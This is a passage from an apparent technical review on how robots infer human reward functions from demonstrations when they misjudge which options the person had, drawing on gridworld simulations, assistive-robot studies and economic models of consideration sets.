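Freedman and colleagues compared the five classes by simulating a robot that learns from demonstrations in four 20-by-20 grids. Each square has a lava level between 0 and 1. A route starts in the top left corner, moves one square at a time in any direction, including diagonally, and ends at the goal in the bottom right corner or after 35 steps. Its reward depends on how much lava it crosses, whether it reaches the goal, and how many steps it takes. The robot is given the value of reaching the goal, which is 2, but has to infer the weights on lava and on each extra step.

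For each grid, the researchers collected every route that would be best under at least one of the candidate reward functions. They drew the person's list and the robot's list at random from this collection, making six pairs of lists for each class in each grid, or 24 cases per class. They threw out any pair where the person's choice was missing from the robot's list.

1. A simulated person demonstrates the best route on their own list, without ever making a mistake.
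2. The robot updates its beliefs about the reward function twice, once using the person's list and once using its own.
3. For each set of beliefs, the robot averages the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and plans the best route for that average.
4. The researchers score both routes by the person's true reward function.

Regret is again the score lost by using the robot's list instead of the person's, and it can be negative. The second measure, entropy change, compares how spread out the two sets of beliefs are. It is positive if the wrong list makes the robot more confident than it should be, and negative if it makes the robot less confident.

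| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation of regret | Typical effect on confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | Too confident |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | Not confident enough |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | Too confident |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | Not confident enough |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | No clear tendency |

The median regret was zero in every class. The wrong list usually changed the robot's beliefs too little to affect how well it did, so the differences in the means come from a minority of cases.

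The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. That single case accounts for half of all the regret in B3, and without it the mean would be about 1.1 instead of 2.059. The standard error, which indicates how far a mean from 24 cases is likely to be off, is about 1.3 for B3, so the mean is only a rough guide to how harmful such mismatches are on average. For A1 and A2 the standard error is about 0.1, more than twice the size of the means. Freedman and colleagues nevertheless note that regret tends to be negative in A2, and suggest giving the robot a long list of options to make A2 more likely and B3 less likely, whereas *I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends a short list.

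The results for A1 and A2 are opposites down to the last decimal place. Separate random draws would not match so closely, so the A2 cases are presumably the A1 cases with the two lists swapped. If so, the two rows are one set of results, and A2 can look helpful only to the extent that A1 looks harmful.

In the gridworlds, the A2 robots, whose lists were too long, were not confident enough. This is surprising because, if people choose perfectly, a longer list can only rule out more reward functions, which should make the robot too confident, as it did for the commuter's robot in the A2 row. Freedman and colleagues do not explain the gridworld result or report the β they used. One possible cause is near-duplicate options. Suppose a robot that lists the train and the bus adds a second train that is just as fast. If the commuter wants speed, the probability that they take the first train falls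 from 0.88 to 0.47, because the second is equally attractive. If they want a long journey, it barely changes, falling from 0.12 to 0.11. So when the commuter takes the first train, the probability the robot gives to "wants speed" reaches only 0.81, instead of 0.88 with the shorter list. Routes through a grid could easily include many near-duplicates.

### How a robot learns the opposite of the truth

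Freedman and colleagues trace the worst results to cases where the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one of their examples, a person who dislikes both lava and long routes has only two routes available, both bad, and demonstrates the one that crosses slightly less lava.

A robot with a B2 list knows about both of these routes and several others, some of which are shorter than the demonstration and cross the same amount of lava. The robot correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, because they turned down the route with more of it. But it also infers that they like long routes, because they appear to have turned down the shorter ones.

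A B3 list leaves out the route with more lava. Of the routes on the list, the demonstration is the longest and crosses the most lava. The robot therefore infers that the person wants as much lava and as long a route as possible, which gets both weights backwards. When it plans its own route, the mistake can add to its regret on each of up to 35 steps, which presumably explains a regret as large as 24.7.

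The other classes offer some protection against this. In class A, the person's choice is the best option on the robot's list. In B2, the robot's list includes everything on the person's, so any worse option the person turned down is also on the robot's list. B3 is the only class where the robot's list can both add better options that the person never had and omit all the worse ones that they turned down.

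A B3 robot may have no evidence of a problem. Merker and colleagues describe methods in which a robot checks how well its candidate reward functions explain a person's behavior and flags any behavior they cannot explain. Such a check would not help the commuter in the B3 row, because the false explanation fits very well. The robot's model gives the bus a probability of 0.88 under "wants a long journey".

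### A demonstrator who considers only routes to the goal

Random lists show what can go wrong, but not how a person would come to have such a list, so Freedman and colleagues built a fifth gridworld around a bias they considered realistic. People tend to take "goal" to mean the place where you finish, so the simulated person considered only routes that end there. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and its list included one more route, which avoided the lava entirely but didn't end at the goal.

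The person never thought of the better route, so they demonstrated a long one that crosses lava and reaches the goal. The robot assumed that they had compared the two routes and preferred the lava, and it ended up with badly wrong beliefs about the reward. Its regret was 0.666, about three times the average for B2, the class this mismatch belongs to. The entropy change was −0.614, so the robot was also less confident than it should have been.

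A single extra route was enough to cause this. Still, the goal example involves one grid and one bias that the researchers chose, so we can't infer from it how often people's real habits have such effects.

### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, having the wrong list does no harm on average. Suppose the person chooses c. Let R(C, c) be the true reward the robot earns if it interprets c as a choice from list C and acts on what it learns. The regret from using the wrong list is then

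Regret(C_H, C_R) = R(C_H, c) − R(C_R, c)

Now swap the lists, so that the person chooses from C_R and the robot assumes C_H. If the person would still choose c, then

Regret(C_R, C_H) = R(C_R, c) − R(C_H, c) = −Regret(C_H, C_R)

The robot gains in the second case what it loses in the first. If every pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped, these gains and losses cancel, and the expected regret is zero. The same argument works for entropy change.

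The A1 and A2 rows of the commuter table are such a pair. Using the wrong list lowers the robot's belief in the truth from 0.98 to 0.88 in one row and raises it from 0.88 to 0.98 in the other. Swapping the lists in an A3 case gives another A3 case, so the theorem can also apply there, and the mean regret of −0.001 is consistent with the theorem.

A single mismatch can do harm even when expected regret is zero. The standard deviation of regret in A1 and A2 was 0.49, about a quarter of the reward for reaching the goal. A designer who gives a robot one wrong list gets only one of these results, with no opposite mismatch to offset it.

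### Would a person choose the same thing from either list?

The theorem's first condition is that the person would make the same choice from either list. In class A, this holds if the person never makes mistakes, because both lists include the best option. It fails in class B, because the robot's list includes a better option that the person would switch to if they had that list.

It can also fail in class A if the person sometimes makes mistakes, as the Boltzmann rule assumes. A commuter who wants speed will still occasionally walk if they can, but won't with a sprained ankle. Freedman and colleagues avoid this by simulating people who always pick the best option, although the robot's choice rule allows for errors.

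Even when people choose perfectly, the designer cannot know in advance whether a mismatch will belong to class A or class B, because that depends on what the person wants. In the A2 example, the commuter can take the train or the bus, and the robot wrongly adds walking. If the commuter wants speed, the mistake helps, raising the robot's belief in the truth from 0.88 to 0.98. If the commuter wants a long journey, they take the bus, their slowest option. The same mistake then lowers the robot's belief in the truth from 0.88 to 0.50, a B2 mismatch, because the robot thinks the commuter turned down walking, which is even slower. Similarly, the peanut shopper's lists form an A2 mismatch if the shopper likes flashiness and a B2 mismatch if they like value.

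A2 therefore appears to help only when we sort the cases by what the person wanted, which the robot doesn't know. If the robot's prior and choice rule are correct, no wrong list can do better than the right one on average across everything the person might want, because applying Bayes' theorem with the right list already makes the best possible use of the person's choice.

### Is each mistake as likely as its mirror image?

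The second condition is even harder to meet outside a simulation. For every case where the robot wrongly thinks a person considered some route, there must be an equally likely case where the person considered that route and the robot didn't know. Drawing both lists at random from the same collection makes this plausible, but Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random lists are not realistic. Their experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show which mismatches occur in practice.

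The robot's list is likely to be much longer than the person's, because the robot typically assumes that the person chose from every possible trajectory, while people usually think of only a few options. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people to choose something and then list everything that had come to mind, including ideas they had quickly rejected. People typically listed two to four options.

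The options people leave out also follow a pattern. In one of the experiments, 185 participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They rated 66 per cent of the foods that came to mind above average in general, but only 49 per cent above average under the restrictions. Morris and colleagues conclude that people think of options that have usually been good, then choose among them by what suits the occasion. In unusual circumstances, the best option may never come to mind. A robot that listed every dish would then make a class B mistake and tend to underestimate how much the person cared about the special circumstances.

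People may also stop considering an option when they reach an unpleasant part of it. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had people plan sequences of two to eight moves, in which each move won or lost them money. Participants tended to stop evaluating a sequence when they reached a large loss. For some groups, an even larger gain lay beyond the loss, so they lost money by stopping there, but they still did it. A model in which people evaluated every sequence to the end correctly predicted 77 per cent of their choices. A model in which they could stop at large losses, and had also learned to favour states that had usually paid well, predicted 91 per cent.

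A similar habit would mislead a robot in the lava grids. Someone who stops considering a route at the first square of lava will never find out that it is a short cut. If the robot counts this route among the person's options, it will infer that they would rather walk a long way than cross one square of lava, and so overestimate how much they dislike lava. The opposite mistake seems unlikely, because it would require a robot designed to ignore short cuts through lava that the person considers.

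False beliefs can also shorten the list of options a person considers. A commuter who wrongly thinks the trains are on strike will take the bus, even if the robot knows the trains are running. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) show that people's feedback can reflect mistaken beliefs about how their environment works, and that standard methods can wrongly treat these beliefs as preferences.

People's options may also be related to their tastes. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) uses the term choice set confounding for cases where the options someone has depend on who they are. A keen walker, for instance, may know footpaths that other commuters don't. If a designer gives the robot the same list for everyone, the person's list varies with their tastes and the robot's does not, so there is no reason to expect a given pair of lists to be equally likely with the person's and the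 robot's swapped.

Economists have found that mistakes about people's options can bias estimates in one direction. Li, Adamowicz and Swait (2015), in *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures*, simulated people who first ruled out any option that failed to meet a cutoff and then chose among the rest. The researchers then used standard models to estimate the value of what people gain or lose from a change. Models that ignored the first step, or got it wrong, underestimated this value by 30 to 50 per cent, and averaging over more people who choose this way would not remove the error.

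## Is it safer to credit a person with too many options or too few?

Designers rarely know exactly which options a person had, but they can choose whether to assume too many or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options the person might have had, while Jonnavittula and Losey, in *I Know What You Meant* (2020), argue for a short one. In Freedman and colleagues' gridworlds, robots whose lists were too long tended to be underconfident, but Jonnavittula and Losey found such robots overconfident.

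Most of this disagreement goes away if we look at which options we credit a person with instead of how many. In both papers, the worst errors come from crediting someone with a better option than any they really had.

### The user who spills the coffee

Jonnavittula and Losey design robot arms for people with physical disabilities. In their main example, a user steers an arm with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright. An expert could keep the cup nearly level, but this user struggles with the controls and spills at least three quarters of the coffee every time. The robot starts with equal probability on two reward functions, one that rewards keeping the cup upright and one that rewards spilling the coffee.

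Suppose a demonstration can spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the coffee (the numbers in this example are not from the paper). The reward is the share left in the cup if the goal is "keep it upright" and the share spilled if it is "spill it", with β = 4. The user's demonstrations all spill 75 per cent.

| Robot's list (per cent spilled) | Belief in "keep it upright" after one demonstration | After three |
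| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 75, 100 (the user's real options) | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Standard methods use the first list because they assume that a person could have demonstrated any trajectory. The robot therefore infers that the user rejected three better ways to carry the cup, and it treats each repeated demonstration as more evidence of this. If the robot instead uses the options the user really had, it draws the correct conclusion from the same demonstrations, because the user could have spilled everything and didn't.

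### What the four propositions prove

Jonnavittula and Losey analyse the two kinds of error under strong assumptions. They assume that the user always picks the best option they have (β goes to infinity), that the demonstration is on the robot's list, and that no two trajectories earn the same reward. The robot then keeps a reward function if the demonstration is the best item on its list under that function, and rules it out otherwise.

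The first proposition concerns the robot's confidence. Extra options can only rule out more reward functions, so a robot with too long a list ends up with at most as many candidates as a robot with the right list, and a robot with too short a list ends up with at least as many. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore call long lists risk-seeking and short ones risk-averse, and they measure the difference by entropy. However, fewer candidates guarantee lower entropy only if the prior is fairly even. If a robot gives three reward functions probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and a longer list rules out the first, the robot is left with two equally likely candidates and is less sure than before.

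According to the second proposition, a robot with too long a list of the user's options can become certain of the wrong reward function. The list may include something the user would have preferred but couldn't do. The demonstration is then not the best option on the list under the true reward function, so the robot gives that function a probability of zero.

The third proposition describes the worst case of crediting a person with too few options, where the robot assumes the demonstration was the only one. The demonstration is then the best option under every reward function, so the robot keeps its prior over reward functions.

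These two worst cases are the main argument for short lists of options. If the user's choice was the best of everything they could do, it is also the best of any shorter list of those options that includes it. So a list that only leaves out real options can never rule out the user's true goal.

This guarantee fails if people make mistakes. Suppose a commuter who wants speed could take the train, take the bus or walk, and takes the bus out of habit. If the robot from the earlier commuter example lists all three options, the probability it assigns to "wants speed" stays at 0.50. If it lists only the train and the bus, that probability falls to 0.12, so the robot is confidently wrong even though both options on its list were real.

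The fourth proposition rules out an obvious remedy, which is to wait until the user has demonstrated all their options. People who are teaching a task try to do it well, so they rarely show their worst options. If a user has n options, with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability that the worst one appears at least once in N demonstrations is at most

1 − [(n − 2 + exp β) / (n − 1 + exp β)]^N

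The bound comes from the case most favourable to the worst option, where one option has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. The user then demonstrates the worst option with probability 1 / (n − 1 + exp β) each time. Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of a user who can tilt a cup or flip it over, with β = 5. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen a flip is at most 29 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take nearly 450 demonstrations.

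### Making up worse alternatives

The robot needs those bad options on its list, because without them a mediocre demonstration is no evidence of care. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore have the robot invent them. It starts with the demonstrations it has recorded and generates three kinds of alternative to each:

- **Noisier.** The robot bends the trajectory at random, as if the user had nudged the joystick the wrong way.
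- **Sparser.** It looks for a similar trajectory that takes less input from the user.
- **Steadier.** It looks for a similar trajectory in which the user changes the input less from moment to moment.

For the sparser alternative, the robot picks the sequence of joystick inputs U that minimises

‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

ξ is the demonstration and g(U) is the trajectory that the inputs would produce. The first term keeps the two similar, the second penalises the total amount of input, and λ sets the balance between these terms. For the steadier alternative, the second term becomes λ Σ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖², which penalises changes between consecutive inputs.

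The robot then applies the usual choice rule to the demonstrations and these alternatives, in effect treating a demonstration as the best the user can do. In the coffee example, the alternatives spill more than the user did, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated users in four environments. In one, the user steers towards a goal while avoiding lava, but can see only a short distance. In two others, the user balances a pole or lands a spacecraft, but can't change the controls as often as they would like. In the last, the user takes three race cars through an obstacle course, but can steer only one at a time. The researchers compared four robots: one that knew the user's real options, one that assumed the user could do anything, one that used only noisy alternatives, and one that used all three kinds.

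The robot that assumed the user could do anything was more confident than the one that knew the real options. The two robots with invented lists were less confident. The one with all three kinds of alternative worked out what the users wanted despite their poor demonstrations. But every simulated user had some limitation, so these tests don't show how the method treats a skilled user.

The researchers then recruited ten students to teach a seven-joint robot arm with a two-axis joystick. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks:

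| Task | What made it hard |
| --- | --- |
| Drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle | The arm had to rotate round the obstacle, but users could control only the position of its hand |
| Stack a marker precisely | The researchers added random noise to the arm's motion |
| Carry coffee upright | Moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup |

The robot that assumed users could do anything learned to copy their flawed demonstrations. The robot that considered all three kinds of alternative estimated the true reward more accurately and had lower regret, measured against the best possible trajectory. In a survey, the students also rated it higher than the other two robots.

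The noise-only robot also had a short list, so length alone cannot explain why the other robot did better. The simpler alternatives presumably helped because they resembled what a less careful user would have done.

The study tested only ten students, not the assistive-robot users for whom the method is intended. The researchers also created the difficulties and knew what each student was trying to do. The study therefore shows that the method can discount unintended errors, but not that it can recognise a deliberate tilt. Jonnavittula and Losey add that the settings for generating alternatives need tuning and may depend on the environment.

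### Why an extra option can raise or lower confidence

The choice rule determines exactly what happens when a robot adds an option x to its list. The probability of the observed choice under each reward function r gets multiplied by

1 − P(x | r, C with x added)

This is the chance that a person with that reward function would not have chosen x. An extra option therefore counts most against the reward functions under which people would often have chosen it.

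A small example shows that this can push the robot's belief in either direction. Each option scores 0, 1 or 2 on a single feature. The person's weight on that feature is either 0 or 2, which the robot initially considers equally likely, and β = 1. The person chooses an option that scores 1.

| Scores of the options on the robot's list | Belief that the weight is 2 |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 1 | 0.64 |
| 0, 1 and a copy of the 1 | 0.58 |
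| 0, 1 and another 0 | 0.70 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.26 |

Someone who cares about the feature would often have picked the copy instead, so adding it makes their actual choice less likely and weakens the evidence. They would seldom have picked a second option that scores 0, so adding one strengthens the evidence. They would have been most drawn to an option that scores 2, so adding one they never had leads the robot to the wrong conclusion.

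This can explain the opposite findings on confidence. The gridworld lists may have contained many near-duplicate routes, which would have made the robots less confident. Near-duplicates don't affect Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs, because they assume that no two trajectories have the same reward and that people never mistakenly choose an option that is nearly as good as the best one.

Bobu and colleagues, who found that people don't treat near-identical routes as separate options, propose a choice rule called LESS to correct for this:

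P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β · r(c)) / Σ s(c, c′)

The function s measures how similar two options are in their features, and the sum runs over the whole list. An option with many near-copies has a large denominator, so the copies share roughly the weight of a single option. If s counts only exact copies, the extra 1 and the extra 0 in the table both leave the belief at 0.64. LESS does not correct for the 2, because it is a different option.

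LESS improves on the Boltzmann rule only if people group similar options. Bobu and colleagues tested both rules on simulated demonstrators, and the learner that used the same rule as the demonstrators inferred their wishes more accurately. When the demonstrators followed LESS, the Boltzmann learner learned too little from demonstrations with many similar alternatives and too much from unusual ones.

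The same paper also describes a practical problem with long lists. Nobody can list every trajectory of a robot arm, so designers typically draw a random sample. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people demonstrate how to carry a mug, then interpreted each demonstration with ten different random samples. With the Boltzmann rule, the robot's confidence could change considerably from one sample to another. In a task where the arm had to avoid a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results with samples of up to 100 trajectories, and the two rules were equally consistent with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. They had no record of what each person wanted, so they could not tell which rule was more accurate.

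### Which options to leave out

For people who choose perfectly, a list that contains only some of their real options belongs to class A1, which did little harm on average in the gridworlds. A list that contains all their real options and some others belongs to A2 if they had the best option, and to B2 if they didn't.

Freedman and colleagues reason that giving the robot a long list of assumed options makes B3 less likely. B3 is the class with the worst errors, where the robot's list includes an option better than any the person had and also lacks one the person did have. This reasoning works well if the person already had the best option. But if the person has limited abilities or knowledge, each option added to the list may be better than anything they could have done, which leads to B2.

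The coffee example supports each recommendation in part. Listing all five demonstrations is a B2 mismatch and lowers the robot's belief in "keep it upright" to 0.12. Removing the option of spilling everything makes it a B3 mismatch and lowers the belief further, to 0.05. The robot should include the worse things a person could have done, as Freedman and colleagues recommend, and exclude the better things the person could not have done, as Jonnavittula and Losey recommend.

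A designer can't rank a person's options without knowing what the person wants, but may know which options the person certainly had. For example, someone who can steer a cup across a table with many small corrections could also have made fewer. It is therefore sensible to add sparser and steadier inputs to the options the robot assumes the person had, even before it has learned whether the person cares about spilling.

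Noisy alternatives are less certain to be real options, because a random bend could straighten the cup in a way the user never could. Outside robotics, there may be no obvious measure of what is easier. For the shopper who bought the flashy peanuts, the only safe alternative to list is buying nothing. If the robot considers only that alternative, it learns very little from the purchase.

### What a short list costs

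A robot that assumes the demonstration was the person's only option learns nothing from it and acts on its prior. Suppose a designer gives this robot a prior belief of 0.9 that users care more about speed than about spilled coffee. The robot will keep rushing and spilling, however often a careful user shows it otherwise. Jonnavittula and Losey would call this robot risk-averse because they compare its confidence with that of a robot that knows the user's real options. Their term does not account for how much damage the robot's actions might do.

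Crediting a person with too few options can also leave the robot with a less accurate belief than it had before the demonstration. Suppose a skilled user could have kept the cup upright but doesn't care, and happens to spill 75 per cent. The robot starts with even odds on "keep it upright" and "doesn't care". If it assumes the user could only have spilled 75 or 100 per cent, its belief in "keep it upright" rises to 0.59, because 75 per cent is the smaller spill. If it had considered all five options, that belief would have fallen to 0.14. The third proposition does not cover this case, because a user who doesn't care gives every trajectory the same reward.

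The better choice therefore depends on who is teaching the robot. A robot that compares every demonstration with something clumsier will credit skilled but indifferent users with care they didn't take, while one that compares every demonstration with perfection will mistake less able users' limitations for their wishes. Jonnavittula and Losey make a reasonable case for accepting the first error in assistive robotics, where many users have trouble with the controls.

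### Later tests

Later studies have tested parts of this advice, though the four described here don't repeat the direct comparison between long and short lists. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train neural networks to score each demonstration above randomly bent versions of it. Each comparison has only two options, so the list is extremely short. The robot also learns from corrections and from rankings of its own behaviour.

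In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method did about as well as a Bayesian learner that already knew which features mattered. The simulated people gave demonstrations that served their goals well, so the experiment did not test limited users. The method assumes nearly optimal demonstrations, which limited users may be unable to give. For instance, someone who couldn't reach across a table would bias every demonstration in the same way, and randomly bent versions of those demonstrations probably wouldn't reveal the bias.

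Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, tested learning from limited demonstrators more directly. Users taught a robot arm to pick up an object, using a joystick that moved the arm along only one axis at a time. A robot that copied the users' actions took 100 seconds, while one using the researchers' method took 12. Another method, which adds noise to demonstrations and learns to score the noisier versions lower, failed to learn the task in simulation. This agrees with the earlier finding that noisy alternatives alone are not enough.

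The faster method avoids choice sets altogether. It gives each state in a demonstration a value that rises as the goal gets nearer:

value = δ^(T − t)

When the robot explores a new route between states whose values it can estimate reliably, it fills in the values of the states along that route. Its reward at each step is the increase in value, so it can discover shortcuts that the demonstrator couldn't take. In a gridworld where the demonstrator moved only horizontally and vertically, this was the only method that found the diagonal route.

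Li, Jain and colleagues point out that their method suits only tasks with a clear goal state. The method never lists the person's options, but it makes a strong assumption about them by treating every detour as a result of the person's limitations. If someone walked round a rug to protect it, a robot trained this way would probably learn to cut across the rug.

Other evidence suggests that invented alternatives need to resemble real failures. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three models that watch videos of robots and score how well they perform a task. The models agreed with people on which of two attempts was better in 72 to 77 per cent of comparisons for simple pick-and-place tasks. For tool use, they agreed in only 52 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. One of the models had learned to recognise failure from altered recordings of successful attempts.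 Tian and colleagues argue that such recordings can't reproduce the ways robots really fail.

They then gave a different model examples of real failures. Written descriptions hardly helped, but adding videos improved its accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. Adding moment-by-moment scores as well improved it by about 10 per cent even on pouring and tool use. These models don't use a choice rule with a list of options, and they did not compare real and invented failures in the same model. The results therefore support Jonnavittula and Losey's realistic alternatives only indirectly.

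A designer can also have the robot ask the person instead of guessing. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot check how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If a cup stays upright every time but its distance from a laptop varies widely, the person was probably paying attention to the cup and may have neglected the laptop. The robot then tells the person that it is unsure about the laptop and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these requests helped the robot recover the reward more accurately.

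This works for people who forgot about something or had too much to attend to at once. It may not work for the user with the coffee, who spills about the same amount every time. The tilt of the cup hardly varies, so the robot would probably conclude that the user chose it carefully. Even if the robot asked about the tilt, the same limitation would affect another demonstration. It would be better for the robot to carry one cup upright and another at an angle, then ask which the user prefers, because the user would not need to be able to perform either motion.

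## Can the options a person considered be recovered from what they chose?

A robot could try to infer from a person's behaviour which options they considered, instead of guessing. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because a shopper who never buys a brand may dislike it or may never have noticed it. They call the options a person evaluates the consideration set. Researchers cannot recover this set from choices made from a single, unchanging menu, but they sometimes can if the menu changes and they know enough about how the changes affect attention.

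### One menu, several explanations

The standard model has two stages. A person first ends up with some set of options and then chooses from it. As Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, explain, Charles Manski proposed in 1977 to add up the probabilities over all the sets the person might have had:

P(c | r) = Σ P(c | r, C) · P(C)

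The sum runs over every choice set C that contains the chosen option c. The first factor depends on the person's taste, and we can use the Boltzmann rule to calculate it. The second is the probability that the person considered exactly the options in C.

Suppose a shopper always notices the flashy pack of peanuts, notices the cheap one on a fraction q of trips, and always buys one of the two. If the shopper chooses the flashy pack with probability t after noticing both, the overall probability of buying it is (1 − q) + q · t. A robot sees the shopper buy the flashy pack on 80 per cent of trips.

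| Notices the cheap pack | Chooses flashy after noticing both | Buys flashy overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of trips | 80% | 80% |
| 40% of trips | 50% | 80% |
| 25% of trips | 20% | 80% |

The shopper prefers the flashy pack in the first row, is indifferent in the second, and prefers the cheap pack in the third. Watching more trips makes the estimate of 80 per cent more precise but does not help the robot choose between the rows. The robot can conclude only that the shopper notices the cheap pack on at least 20 per cent of trips, because they buy it that often.

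Some researchers accept this ambiguity and report every taste that fits the data. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) assume nothing about which options people considered except a minimum number, and they let those options depend on people's tastes in any way. They applied the method to households choosing a car insurance deductible, the part of a claim the household pays itself. They found that more than three in four households made choices that make sense only if they considered a limited set of deductibles.

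### When an option disappears

Removing an option can show whether a person had noticed it. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that if someone overlooks an option, taking it away does not change what else they consider. If Γ(S) stands for the options a person considers when S is available, then

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Suppose a person chooses x, but chooses something else when y is removed. If they had overlooked y, they would have considered the same options as before and chosen x again. So they must have noticed y and chosen x over it, which means they prefer x to y.

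The paper illustrates this with a customer who visits only the first of a supermarket's two aisles. The products are oats, muesli, granola and cornflakes, and the customer likes them in that order. Each aisle holds two products. Cornflakes and granola go in the first aisle whenever they are in stock. Muesli cannot share an aisle with cornflakes because both come in big boxes, and oats go in the first aisle only if there is space left.

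| In stock | In the first aisle | The customer buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | Cornflakes, granola | Granola |
| All except cornflakes | Granola, muesli | Muesli |
| Muesli and oats | Muesli, oats | Oats |

A robot that knows only what was in stock and what the customer bought can still work out part of the customer's ranking. Removing the cornflakes changes the purchase from granola to muesli, so the customer prefers granola to cornflakes. Removing the granola as well changes the purchase from muesli to oats, so the customer prefers muesli to granola, and therefore to cornflakes. A robot that assumed the customer saw every product would conclude the opposite, because this customer never buys muesli when cornflakes are in stock.

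Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that chaining such reversals together in this way reveals everything that can be learned about preferences under their assumption. Someone whose choices are perfectly consistent produces no reversals, so nothing can be learned about their preferences. They may have compared every option or noticed only the one they chose.

A single reversal is also conclusive only if people never choose by mistake. Under the Boltzmann rule, the customer might have switched from muesli to oats by chance, so the robot would need many purchases from each menu. The assumption about attention can also fail on a crowded shelf, where removing one overlooked product may make another easier to notice.

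### When people notice options by chance

With repeated choices, a robot can also learn from how much the probabilities change. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a person who notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others, and picks the best option they notice. If they notice nothing, they choose nothing. The probability of choosing a from menu A is

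P(a | A) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b))

where the product runs over every b in A that the person prefers to a. The person has to notice a and miss everything better.

Suppose the peanut shopper prefers the cheap pack but notices it with a probability of only 0.2, compared with 0.9 for the flashy pack.

| On the shelf | Buys cheap | Buys flashy | Buys nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both packs | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
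| Cheap only | 0.20 | – | 0.80 |
| Flashy only | – | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Removing the flashy pack does not change purchases of the cheap one, because the shopper already bought the cheap pack whenever they noticed it. Removing the cheap pack raises purchases of the flashy one from 0.72 to 0.90. The shopper therefore prefers the cheap pack, although they buy the flashy one more than three times as often. If the shopper always noticed every option and followed the Boltzmann rule, removing either pack would increase purchases of the other.

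When only one pack is on the shelf, the shopper buys it exactly as often as they notice it. Even if the shop always stocks two, Manzini and Mariotti show that the robot can calculate attention from how often the shopper buys nothing. Suppose there is also an own-brand pack, which the shopper notices half the time, and let N(a, b) be the probability of buying nothing when a and b are on the shelf. Then

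γ(cheap) = 1 − √[N(cheap, flashy) × N(cheap, own) / N(flashy, own)] = 1 − √(0.08 × 0.40 / 0.05) = 0.20

If we know how often a person chooses each option, or nothing, from every possible menu, at most one preference ranking and one set of attention probabilities can fit the data. But ten options make more than a thousand menus, and outside an experiment there may be no record of the trips on which a shopper bought nothing.

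The proof also assumes that the chance that a person considers an option doesn't depend on what else is on offer. If that chance can vary freely with the menu, the model fits any data. The attraction effect, in which adding an inferior version of a product can make people more likely to choose the original, suggests that the chance does vary. Masatlioglu and colleagues cite experiments by Lehmann and Pan which suggest that new products cause this effect by changing what people consider. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, adding an option can never make another one more likely to be chosen.

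### Using prices instead of menus

Shops rarely withdraw products for research, but they often change prices. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows that price changes can also separate taste from attention. In standard models where people consider every product and dislike paying an extra pound equally for each, a small increase in the price of A moves as many customers to B as the same increase in the price of B moves to A. Inattention breaks this symmetry if prices affect which products people notice.

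In the simplest version, customers keep a default, such as their current insurance plan, unless its price prompts them to compare all the plans. Let μ be the probability that they compare, which depends on the default's price p₀, and let P₀ and Pⱼ be the market shares of the default and a rival plan j. Then

(1/μ) · ∂μ/∂p₀ = (∂Pⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂P₀/∂pⱼ) / Pⱼ

Suppose the rival has 10 per cent of customers. Raising the default's price by £1 increases the rival's share by 0.9 percentage points, while raising the rival's price by £1 increases the default's share by only 0.4 points. The difference of 0.5 points is 5 per cent of the rival's share, so the increase in the default's price raised the number of people comparing plans by about 5 per cent.

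This gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone would compare plans if the default became expensive enough, or that μ follows a particular curve. The method can't detect inattention if attention doesn't respond to prices, because responses can then be symmetric even though many people never look at the alternatives.

An experiment tested a version of the model in which each product has its own probability of being noticed. In it, 149 students each made 50 choices from random selections drawn from ten products, at random prices. More expensive products were more likely to appear on the screen. A model that assumed the students had seen all ten products estimated the effect of price on their choices at −0.054, compared with −0.173 when the real selections were used. It underestimated the students' aversion to high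 prices because expensive products were chosen more often partly as a result of appearing more often. The model with limited consideration, which also had no information about the selections, gave −0.196 or −0.157, depending on the method of estimation.

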